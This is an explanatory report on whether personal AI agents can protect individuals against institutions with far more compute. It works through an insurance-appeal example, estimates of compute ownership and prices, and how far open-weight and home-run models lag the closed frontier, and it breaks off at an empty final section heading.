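# Can personal AI agents counterbalance institutions that command far more compute?

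## What is a personal AI agent, and what would count as a counterbalance?

A personal AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks for one person. It can search the web, write letters, fill in forms, negotiate a price or file a complaint. Such agents became a mass-market product in 2026. Many of the tasks people want them to do involve insurers, banks, employers, retailers and government offices, many of which run their own AI with far more computing power than a household could pay for. In this report, "institution" means a company or state body that deals with many individuals and has its own AI. Researchers, companies and campaigners disagree about whether personal agents can protect people against institutions, or whether the side with more computing power wins anyway.

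Suppose a woman has a scan that her doctor ordered, and her health insurer refuses to pay the $2,000 bill because it says the scan was not medically necessary. She believes the refusal is wrong. She can appeal, but she would have to read a long policy, collect records from the clinic and meet a deadline, and the insurer's staff handle such appeals every day.

### Models, compute and agents

A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Both use compute, meaning processing power. The developer pays for training in advance, and the same trained model then serves every customer, but inference costs money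 on every use. Two sides with the same model can therefore still be unequal, because the side that can afford more inference can get longer reasoning about a hard question, more attempts at it, or more agents working at once.

Many leading developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download and run without asking the developer.

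A model alone only turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when a developer surrounds it with software that supplies tools, memory and a loop. In the insurance case, the software gives the model a goal ("get this claim paid") and a list of available actions. The model's output names an action, such as opening the refusal letter, and the software performs it and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the appeal is ready or the agent needs the user's approval. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) similarly defines an agent as a system that can plan and act towards goals in complex environments with limited human input.

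### The agents people have now

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched an agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Meta says Muse turns a goal into a plan and then works on it alone, opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating for the user. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed three weeks later with Dots, which also run continuously. The user sets what they may do without asking. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, and spotting that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300, then starting a refund request once the user approves. Appealing an insurance decision would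 not be very different from these tasks.

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI have also released personal agents since mid-2026 (Colville, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, 2026).

Meta has published the clearest user numbers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. A quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. But not everyone who sets up an agent goes on to use it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, which showed that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. There is no comparable figure for Dots. OpenAI counts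 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, but that includes everyone who asks the chatbot a question. None of these figures measures how many people have used an agent against an institution rather than to buy something.

### Unequal agents

Agents also differ in price, and what they can do varies with price. Muse is free, but users pay for more advanced models or more tokens, the small units of text that models process. OpenAI first offered dots with a $100-a-month subscription, then added them to the $20 tier on 2 December after reducing the compute they need (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). It also introduced a $500 monthly plan (Forlini, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, 2026).

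*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for such differences. It defines agentic inequality as the gaps in power, and in how people fare, that can arise when some people have agents and others have none, or when some have better agents or more of them. The framework's three dimensions are availability, quality and quantity.

For an agent to be available to someone, it must be offered to them, which depends on the market, the law and local infrastructure, and they must be able to use it, which depends on money, language and digital skill. Muse is for adults only, and Dots did not reach the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area until December. Even a policyholder with a subscription may not know what to ask for.

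Quality covers the agent's core intelligence, speed, reliability, tool use and disposition (for example, how aggressive or accommodating it is in a negotiation). An agent can be strong in some of these and weak in others. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most, since intelligence determines how hard a task the agent can manage and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. In the insurance case, the policyholder's agent might reason as well as the insurer's and still be at a disadvantage because only the insurer's agent can search the insurer's past decisions.

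Quantity is the number of agents a side can run at once. Several modest agents can sometimes beat a single better one, especially if they use different models, prompts or tools. But when the agents are much alike, their outputs overlap, and adding more may bring sharply diminishing returns, according to research that Sharp and colleagues review. An insurer with a thousand copies of one model can answer a thousand appeals in the same hour, but it should not expect a reply a thousand times as good if it sets them all on a single appeal. Individuals may also gain access to multiple agents, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported that users would soon be able to control several Dots.

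Sharp and colleagues give two reasons to treat unequal access to AI agents as more than the old digital divide. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents may compete with each other directly, so a gap in capability can mean a worse deal for the weaker party. They do not predict that inequality will grow. Widely available agents could equally take over form-filling and comparison shopping that are now too much for people with little time or money. They add that people with few other resources are likely to depend on agents most, and so to suffer most when an agent works badly or the service goes down.

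### Three degrees of control

A richer customer can buy a better agent and more use of it. But a $500 subscriber has about as much control over the agent as a free user, because someone else owns it in both cases.

With a rented agent, the company keeps the weights, the machines and the software around the model. Meta provides the dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off portion of a larger computer, that holds both Muse and the user's data. A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers and, after one approval, stays signed in to a website until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's security-advice page *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). For the policyholder, that website might be the clinic portal that holds her medical file. The company also determines how good the agent is from day to day. In November OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks among several models, some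 much cheaper to run than its best. OpenAI designs the routing, though the customer may lose nothing by it, since OpenAI reports that its newer models do better on demanding tasks while producing less text. Sharp and colleagues point out that people who reach a model through its provider may have little say over updates and may be unable to adapt the weights to their own data.

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Kapoor and colleagues would class such an agent as a platform agent, which is controlled by a company that also profits from the transactions it handles. They distinguish this from an agent advocate, which its user controls and which serves the user's interests. Constantin notes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) that Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. The promise has some value, but ordinary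 customers have little means of checking whether Meta keeps it.

Now suppose that the policyholder, or more plausibly a consumer group acting for her, downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers. The developer can no longer withdraw, downgrade or quietly change that copy. But the server company sets the price and can close the account, and it can technically read the medical records unless the user arranges encryption that covers the data while the model is working on it. The user also takes on work that a provider used to do. Sharp and colleagues argue that once the weights are free, compute and engineering skill become the limits, and richer users have more of both.

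People have the most control over an agent when they run an open-weight model on their own machine. No provider sees their records or can stop the agent halfway through an appeal. But one computer's memory and speed limit the size of the model and the number of agents, and somebody in the household has to keep the system working and secure. Users also still depend on developers, because the developer's training choices remain in the weights and users can't get a better model unless a developer releases one. The agent must also use outside services, such as email, a bank or the insurer's website, and whoever runs those can block it.

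### Four standards of success

People who argue over whether agents can "balance" institutions often have different results in mind. There are at least four, and an agent could achieve one without the others.

The most demanding standard in everyday disputes is equal outcomes. An agent meets it if results depend on the merits of the case and not on the gap in resources. A policyholder with a valid claim would then recover as much, and as often, as a large company with its own legal department would on the same facts.

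Improvement is a much lower standard, requiring only that the person do better with an agent than without one. If the policyholder would have given up and her agent wins her half the bill, the agent meets this standard. But because the comparison assumes the insurer already uses AI, she could do better with an agent and still be worse off than a policyholder was before either side had AI.

Deterrence shifts attention from the single dispute to the institution's policy. Here agents succeed if they make mistreatment too costly to be worthwhile. A little arithmetic shows what that takes. Let V be the bill, a the share of wrongly refused patients who appeal, w the share of those appeals that succeed, c the insurer's cost of handling an appeal, and P any penalty it pays on losing one. Leaving aside its reputation, the insurer's average gain from a wrongful refusal is

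V − a × [w × (V + P) + c].

In an invented example, V is $2,000, c is $200, w is one half and there is no penalty. If one patient in ten appeals, the insurer gains $1,880 per wrongful refusal. If agents raise that to nine in ten, the gain falls sharply, to $920, but refusing is still profitable because the worst that usually happens to the insurer is that it pays what it already owed. With nine in ten appealing, a penalty of about $2,050 for each appeal the insurer loses would wipe out the gain, compared with $37,600 if only one in ten appealed. The insurer's own AI increases the gain by lowering c.

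The last standard is protection that holds however much the opponent spends. The usual example is encryption. If the policyholder encrypts her private notes with a sound cipher and keeps the key to herself, the insurer cannot read them by buying more processors. This protection is narrow, because it keeps the notes secret but does not help her get the scan paid for. The insurance appeal itself is unlikely to meet this standard, since a bigger budget can always buy a longer reply or a better expert.

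### Three positions

The first position is that agents can restore balance, provided everybody has one. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Meta sells such agents, and in the same essay Zuckerberg proposes to auction extra compute to those who want to pay. He also expects the defenders of society to stay ahead of criminals by using more compute to get more intelligence "from the same models", which is hard to reconcile with the view that equal access to a model makes the parties equal.

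Others think individuals are structurally outmatched. An insurer has more compute and data than any policyholder, and even an excellent letter can't change the fact that the insurer wrote the policy and holds the money. Colville also worries that the agents may end up controlled by a few companies with reasons to favour partners and advertisers over the user.

The third position is that agents help, but only with law and public institutions behind them. An agent can find the rule and file the appeal, but somebody must have made the rule and be willing to enforce it. Kapoor and colleagues hold a version of this view, and pair user-controlled agents with public access to compute, open standards and market regulation. The insurance calculation tends to support this view, at least on deterrence, because even when nine in ten patients appealed, wrongful refusal stayed profitable until a penalty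 was added.

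## How large is the compute gap?

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Most of the hardware is also in the United States, which has received 72% of new compute since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

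### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many of each type have been sold, mostly from the revenue that Nvidia and other chip companies report. It then converts these counts to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind of calculation that AI models use heavily. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

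Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by combining Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, who account for around half of its data-centre revenue, with analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so it repeats the calculation with a range of plausible values and reports the middle result. For Google's own chips, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, which also depends on memory. The count covers only data-centre chips, so it leaves out gaming cards and phones, which make up most of the AI hardware that individuals own.

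Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running, since installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or 12 million if it is six.

These totals go out of date quickly. World capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, though Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a slower 2.6 times for the latest year. Starting from 20 million, those rates give roughly 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) gives some support for a number of this size. It reported that about 60 very large data centres had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July,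 or 27% of deployed compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. That total is rough because some of the sites were still under construction. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Owners, renters and users

Many AI chips are used by companies that don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and about half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. DeepMind's range is especially wide, at 1 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides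 its chips. Together, the five laboratories were using about 6.1 million, or 38% of the world's compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

Spending has grown even faster than the hardware. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The company has also signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to its stock market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

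But a person in a dispute rarely faces one of these fleets. An insurer that refuses to pay for a scan usually rents its AI from the same cloud companies and developers that serve the policyholder. The insurer can afford far more AI than the policyholder can, but its fleet would still be hundreds of times smaller than Google's.

### One person's share

Dividing 20 million H100-equivalents equally among 8.2 billion people would give one for every 410 people. With 50 to 60 million, there would be about one for every 150.

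Some people own much more than an equal share. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 gaming card at about 840 trillion 8-bit operations a second and its H100 at about 1,980 trillion. The gaming card therefore counts as 0.42 of an H100-equivalent, or about 170 equal shares of the end-2025 total. Google's fleet still has as much computing power as about 12 million of these cards.

In practice the card is worth less than 0.42 suggests. Its memory limits how good a model it can hold, and a single user also makes poor use of it. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. A data centre can read them once and use them for hundreds of customers at the same time, while a person at home gets one answer from the same reading. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model. For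 requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time in milliseconds to serve B users at once is about

869 + 0.5B, for B up to roughly 869.

In an idealised model, the rack produces about 1,150 tokens a second with one user and about 667,000 with 869 users, or 580 times as many. Real systems are slower. So renting a share of a busy machine is usually much cheaper per token than owning an idle one, though the owner has more control.

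Providers don't publish how much compute a $20 monthly subscription buys, but OpenAI's cloud spending allows a rough estimate. Media reports put that spending at $16 billion in 2025, when OpenAI's fleet grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000, and OpenAI paid roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly prices had since risen about 30%, which would raise the estimate to about $2.60. At that price, $20 buys about seven and a half hours a month, or 1% of an H100 running continuously.

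Some of the $20 covers staff and other costs, so a subscriber who uses the full allowance may get more or less compute than this. It is still much more than the average user gets. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve around a billion users, many of whom paid nothing. That comes to about 38 minutes of H100 time per user per month.

### Compute per dispute

On these figures, Google's fleet is nearly 500 million times as large as a $20 subscriber's share. That ratio is a very poor guide to how a dispute between Google and the subscriber would go. Google cannot use all 5 million H100-equivalents against a customer who wants a refund, because the same chips run its search engine, train its models and serve its cloud customers. A more useful comparison is between the amounts of compute each side uses on the dispute itself.

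Take an invented health insurer with 20 million customers and 10,000 H100-equivalents, which at $2.60 an hour would cost about $230 million a year to rent. One customer in ten has a dispute each year, and the insurer uses a tenth of its compute on disputes. The policyholder with the $2,000 scan spends one month of her subscription on the appeal. Let F be the insurer's fleet, s the share of it that handles disputes, T the hours in a year, D the number of disputes and h the hours of compute she uses. The ratio of the insurer's compute to hers is

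R = (s × F × T) / (D × h).

With s = 0.1, F = 10,000, T = 8,760, D = 2 million and h = 7.5, the insurer has 4.4 hours of compute for each dispute and R is about 0.6. She uses more compute on her case than the insurer does, although its fleet is about a million times larger than her share of a data centre.

This result depends on the insurer treating all its disputes alike. If it instead put all its dispute-handling compute on one person's case for a day, it would use 24,000 hours, or 3,200 times her own. This makes no sense for a $2,000 bill, since the compute would cost about $62,000 and every other dispute would wait. It could make sense in a lawsuit that might set a precedent for thousands of other claims. A state agency investigating one journalist may not weigh the cost against a sum in dispute.

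The insurer could also develop a strategy once and reuse it on every customer. Suppose it spends a tenth of its yearly compute for disputes testing which reasons for refusal, and which wordings, lead customers to give up. The policyholder then faces a strategy that took 876,000 hours of work, about 117,000 times what she spent. The testing would cost about $2.3 million, or $1.14 per dispute, and would pay for itself if it saved the insurer more than that on the average dispute.

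| How the insurer uses its compute | Hours behind one case | Ratio to the policyholder's 7.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 2 million disputes | 4.4 | 0.6 to 1 |
| All dispute compute on her for one day | 24,000 | 3,200 to 1 |
| A tenth of the year's dispute compute on one strategy, reused on everyone | 876,000 | 117,000 to 1 |

A compute ratio of 117,000 doesn't make an argument 117,000 times as strong, and the benefit of extra compute varies a great deal between kinds of contest. Still, reuse seems the more worrying case for ordinary people, because it takes little extra compute and an institution can do it without any special interest in them individually.

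Individuals can do the same if somebody organises it. If the 2 million people in dispute with the insurer each gave half an hour of compute to a consumer group, the group would have a million hours, slightly more than the insurer spent on its strategy. But the group would have to find those people and persuade them to share information about their cases that the insurer already has.

Subscribers already pool their compute to some extent, because they share the cost of training. About half of OpenAI's computing fleet in 2025 was used for research and training, and a policyholder who rents the resulting model for $20 benefits from that work, as does the insurer if it rents the same model. The insurer gains an advantage only from what it adds afterwards, or from a better model that the policyholder can't get.

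### The falling price of a given performance

Seven and a half hours of compute also gets more done each year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. They multiplied the lowest token prices available between April 2024 and October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs). They counted tokens because newer models often cost less per token but generate far more tokens while reasoning.

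They then fitted an equation to the results of each test:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t.

Here t is time, and the logit is a transformation that stretches scores near 0% and 100%. The β₁ term accounts for better models costing more, which leaves β₂ as the yearly trend for a fixed score. For instance, a β₂ of −2 would mean the price falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

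For the models that offered the best value, prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Across all models, they fell almost half as fast. The rate also depended heavily on how good a model the user wanted, ranging from a factor of 1.7 a year at the lowest scores on the science test to 31 at the highest. Gundlach and colleagues had so few data points for the software test that they could not rule out that there had been no progress on it.

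In terms of money, this looks good for the policyholder. Epoch AI calculated in May that $300 bought about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or about 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If her appeal takes 100,000 output tokens, it would cost $6 with Opus and $1.20 with Kimi. If prices fell by a factor of five to ten over a year, the $6 appeal would cost between 60 cents and $1.20. If a weak model could already write the appeal, the price may fall at the slower rate, but the appeal would already have been cheap.

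Prices appear to have kept falling in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but Nolan reports that contract discounts and price cuts on new models reduced that growth by about $600 million.

But the insurer gets the lower prices too, so the ratio between their compute budgets doesn't change. Lower prices help the policyholder most in disputes where a certain amount of work is enough, such as finding the right clause and attaching the right records. If both sides respond to a cheaper model by running it for longer, neither gains. Something similar has happened with the tests themselves. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a model through them stayed flat or rose, because developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

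### Could a shortage price individuals out?

Falling prices help buyers only if enough capacity is available, and in 2026 it often wasn't. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending that year and were still not buying enough compute to meet full demand. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter under short-term contracts, which it described in its filing as costing "significantly more" than multi-year deals.

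Subscribers who pay a flat fee may first notice a compute shortage as tighter limits on use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that developers had begun to see rate limits and blocked third-party tools as symptoms of a shortage.

Epoch AI estimated how close the world is to running out of compute. It calculated that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if they ran only Kimi K2.6 on short requests. For the very long requests typical of agents, which have to keep large amounts of text in memory, they could produce only 500 million. Epoch's estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so there may already have been a shortage for long requests. Supply was growing about 3.4 times a year and demand about 10 times.

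Newer figures suggest that supply is growing faster. Li finds that capacity for agents' work grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, because the latest chips improved in memory and communication as well as raw speed. But demand may also have been growing faster than Epoch AI assumed. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google was processing 330 times as many tokens in November 2026 as two years earlier, which is growth by a factor of about 18 a year.

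Consumer disputes would need very little of this compute. Even at 500 million tokens a second, the chips in Epoch AI's calculation could draft 5,000 appeals of 100,000 tokens every second, or about 430 million a day. The threat to individuals is that other buyers would pay more for the same chips. Software companies are obvious candidates, since some Apple engineers can reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens.

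AI developers are also bidding for the chips. In an interview titled *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel argued that the two companies will outbid everybody else because they make more money from each chip. Epoch AI illustrates how quickly their share could grow. If the two companies have 20% of world compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

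This might not be a problem for somebody who rents an agent from one of those companies, since the companies' income depends on selling access. But the interview also covers a shift of compute from inference to training, which would leave less for customers. People who want more control over their agents are more exposed. For example, a consumer group that runs an open-weight model on rented servers has to pay the market price for chips, and would be bidding against OpenAI and Anthropic.

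Epoch AI expects ordinary users to keep some access to AI during a compute shortage. It thinks a shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which are improving fast enough that they should soon match today's best. This is consistent with an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms alone cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Combined with Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 times annual growth in hardware capacity, that would allow roughly ten times as much work of a fixed quality each year, which about matches Epoch AI's figure for growth in demand. Efficiency has already widened access during a shortage in one case, when OpenAI decided in December to add its dots to the $20 plan after reducing the compute they need.

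Price increases would matter most in small disputes. If the cost of an appeal rose from $6 to $60, it would still be worth paying to recover $2,000, but not a $50 fee. In larger disputes, the more likely harm is that the insurer keeps paying for the best available model while the policyholder has to use one that is several months behind.

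## How far behind are the models people can run themselves?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model on sale whose developer keeps its weights private. But the best open-weight models need a server, and models that fit on one gaming graphics card were about a year behind in spring 2026. Both figures probably understate the gap in real work.

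### Measuring the lag

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat it.

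On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Its score has not changed since, so the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Release-day figures therefore show each model's lag at its smallest. Raschka gives several, including 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

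Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in its October 2025 estimate.

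"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Under a test that required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

This helps to explain an apparent mismatch in Epoch AI's figures. Over the same months, the average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the closed frontier, meaning the best score at any given time, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points should take

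8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months,

and not four. Most of the difference comes from the generous test, since the strict one gives six months. The rest seems to come from the pace of progress, which was faster than the trend in the relevant period. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose 11.7 points in eight and a half months, or about 16.5 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take 5.8 months. The 8 points are themselves uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, so nobody should read much into a difference of a few weeks. For somebody who wants to know how old a closed model they were matching in early 2026, six months is the better answer.

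Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures a model's time horizon: how long a task takes a human expert if the model succeeds at it half the time. Mozilla's fit gives a lag of about 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of that size means they could handle tasks

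2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, the best open-weight model would have been at about seven. An appeal against a refused scan would take a person much less than seven hours, and Mozilla's view is that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would bring them level within a year if both trends held. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and that extrapolation is probably more than it can bear.

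### One model, several lags

Looking at a single model is the easiest way to see how much the choice of test matters. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and at least five groups compared it with earlier closed models.

Two of them are government bodies. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated company networks to break into. Breaking into one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the simulated networks, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because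 it has fewer of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested general ability as well as cyber skills, and found a longer lag in general ability.

Among the private estimates, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found the shortest lag of all. For *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) mostly ran their own tests of work that people now give to agents, such as software engineering and web research.

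| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber ability (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Agent tasks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
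| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| Capabilities Index, strict comparison (from Epoch AI's scores) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

These estimates differ by a factor of two for the same model on its release date. GLM-5.2 was also probably the best open-weight model when it came out, so people who used another were further behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and that model's score on Epoch AI's index implies about the same lag.

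AISI concluded that the cyber lag had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's latest model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, then five months old. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. So open-weight models did follow the jump,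 at least in exploit building, but there is little sign that the lag kept shrinking.

### What fits on a home machine

Almost nobody can run these models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to about four bits each (0.54 bytes per parameter in practice), the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, the combined memory of about 47 RTX 5090 gaming cards.

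In August 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a single such card could hold. The card's memory has to cover

weights + cache + overhead,

where the cache stores the text the model is working on. Of the card's 29.8 gibibytes, about 2 go on overhead and 6.6 on the cache for 8,000 tokens of text. The rest has room for a model of about 40 billion parameters. Models of that size were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The lag was shortest on the Artificial Analysis index, at 6.3 months, and longest on LMArena, at 12.4 months. LMArena ranks models by users' votes, so people may have noticed shortcomings that the other tests missed.

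An agent also needs more memory than this calculation allows for. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, and a cache for that many tokens would take 15 gibibytes. That leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters, unless the user shrinks the cache by other means. The policyholder's agent would have to read a long policy and a medical file as well as reason about them.

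Epoch AI has not updated its home-hardware estimate, but its September 2026 scores allow a rough check. The highest-scoring model that clearly fits under the 40-billion-parameter limit is Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, with a score of 145.0. The first closed model to beat that score was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was 12 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, also from April 2026, was over 15 months behind.

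A fair summary is that the home lag was about a year in spring 2026, and the figures above don't show that it has doubled. The 90% interval for Qwen's score runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which would put the lag anywhere between 8 and 16 months. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, released in the same month as Epoch AI's original estimate, was already 8 to 11 months behind on the same index, depending on whether one counts a closed model that scored 0.2 points less. If no better small model had appeared by September, the lag would have grown to more than 16 months, but developers keep releasing them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to one from Meta, Muse Glimmer, as an example of a model that can run on a personal device.

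Mozilla uses the Artificial Analysis index to show how much performance users lose on smaller hardware. Limiting the user to one server lowers the best available score by 10 points, and limiting them to one graphics processor lowers it by 23. The best open-weight model was only three points behind the closed leader. Somebody who wants to keep medical records at home therefore loses far more performance by using smaller hardware than by choosing an open-weight model.

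A model a year behind the best may still be good enough. One developer who commented on the analysis *How far behind are open models* had paid access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming, because it automated the boring work while forcing its user to keep checking the code. Such models are also cheap. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A policyholder loses very little by using the weaker model if it can handle the appeal.

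### Why the true gap may be larger

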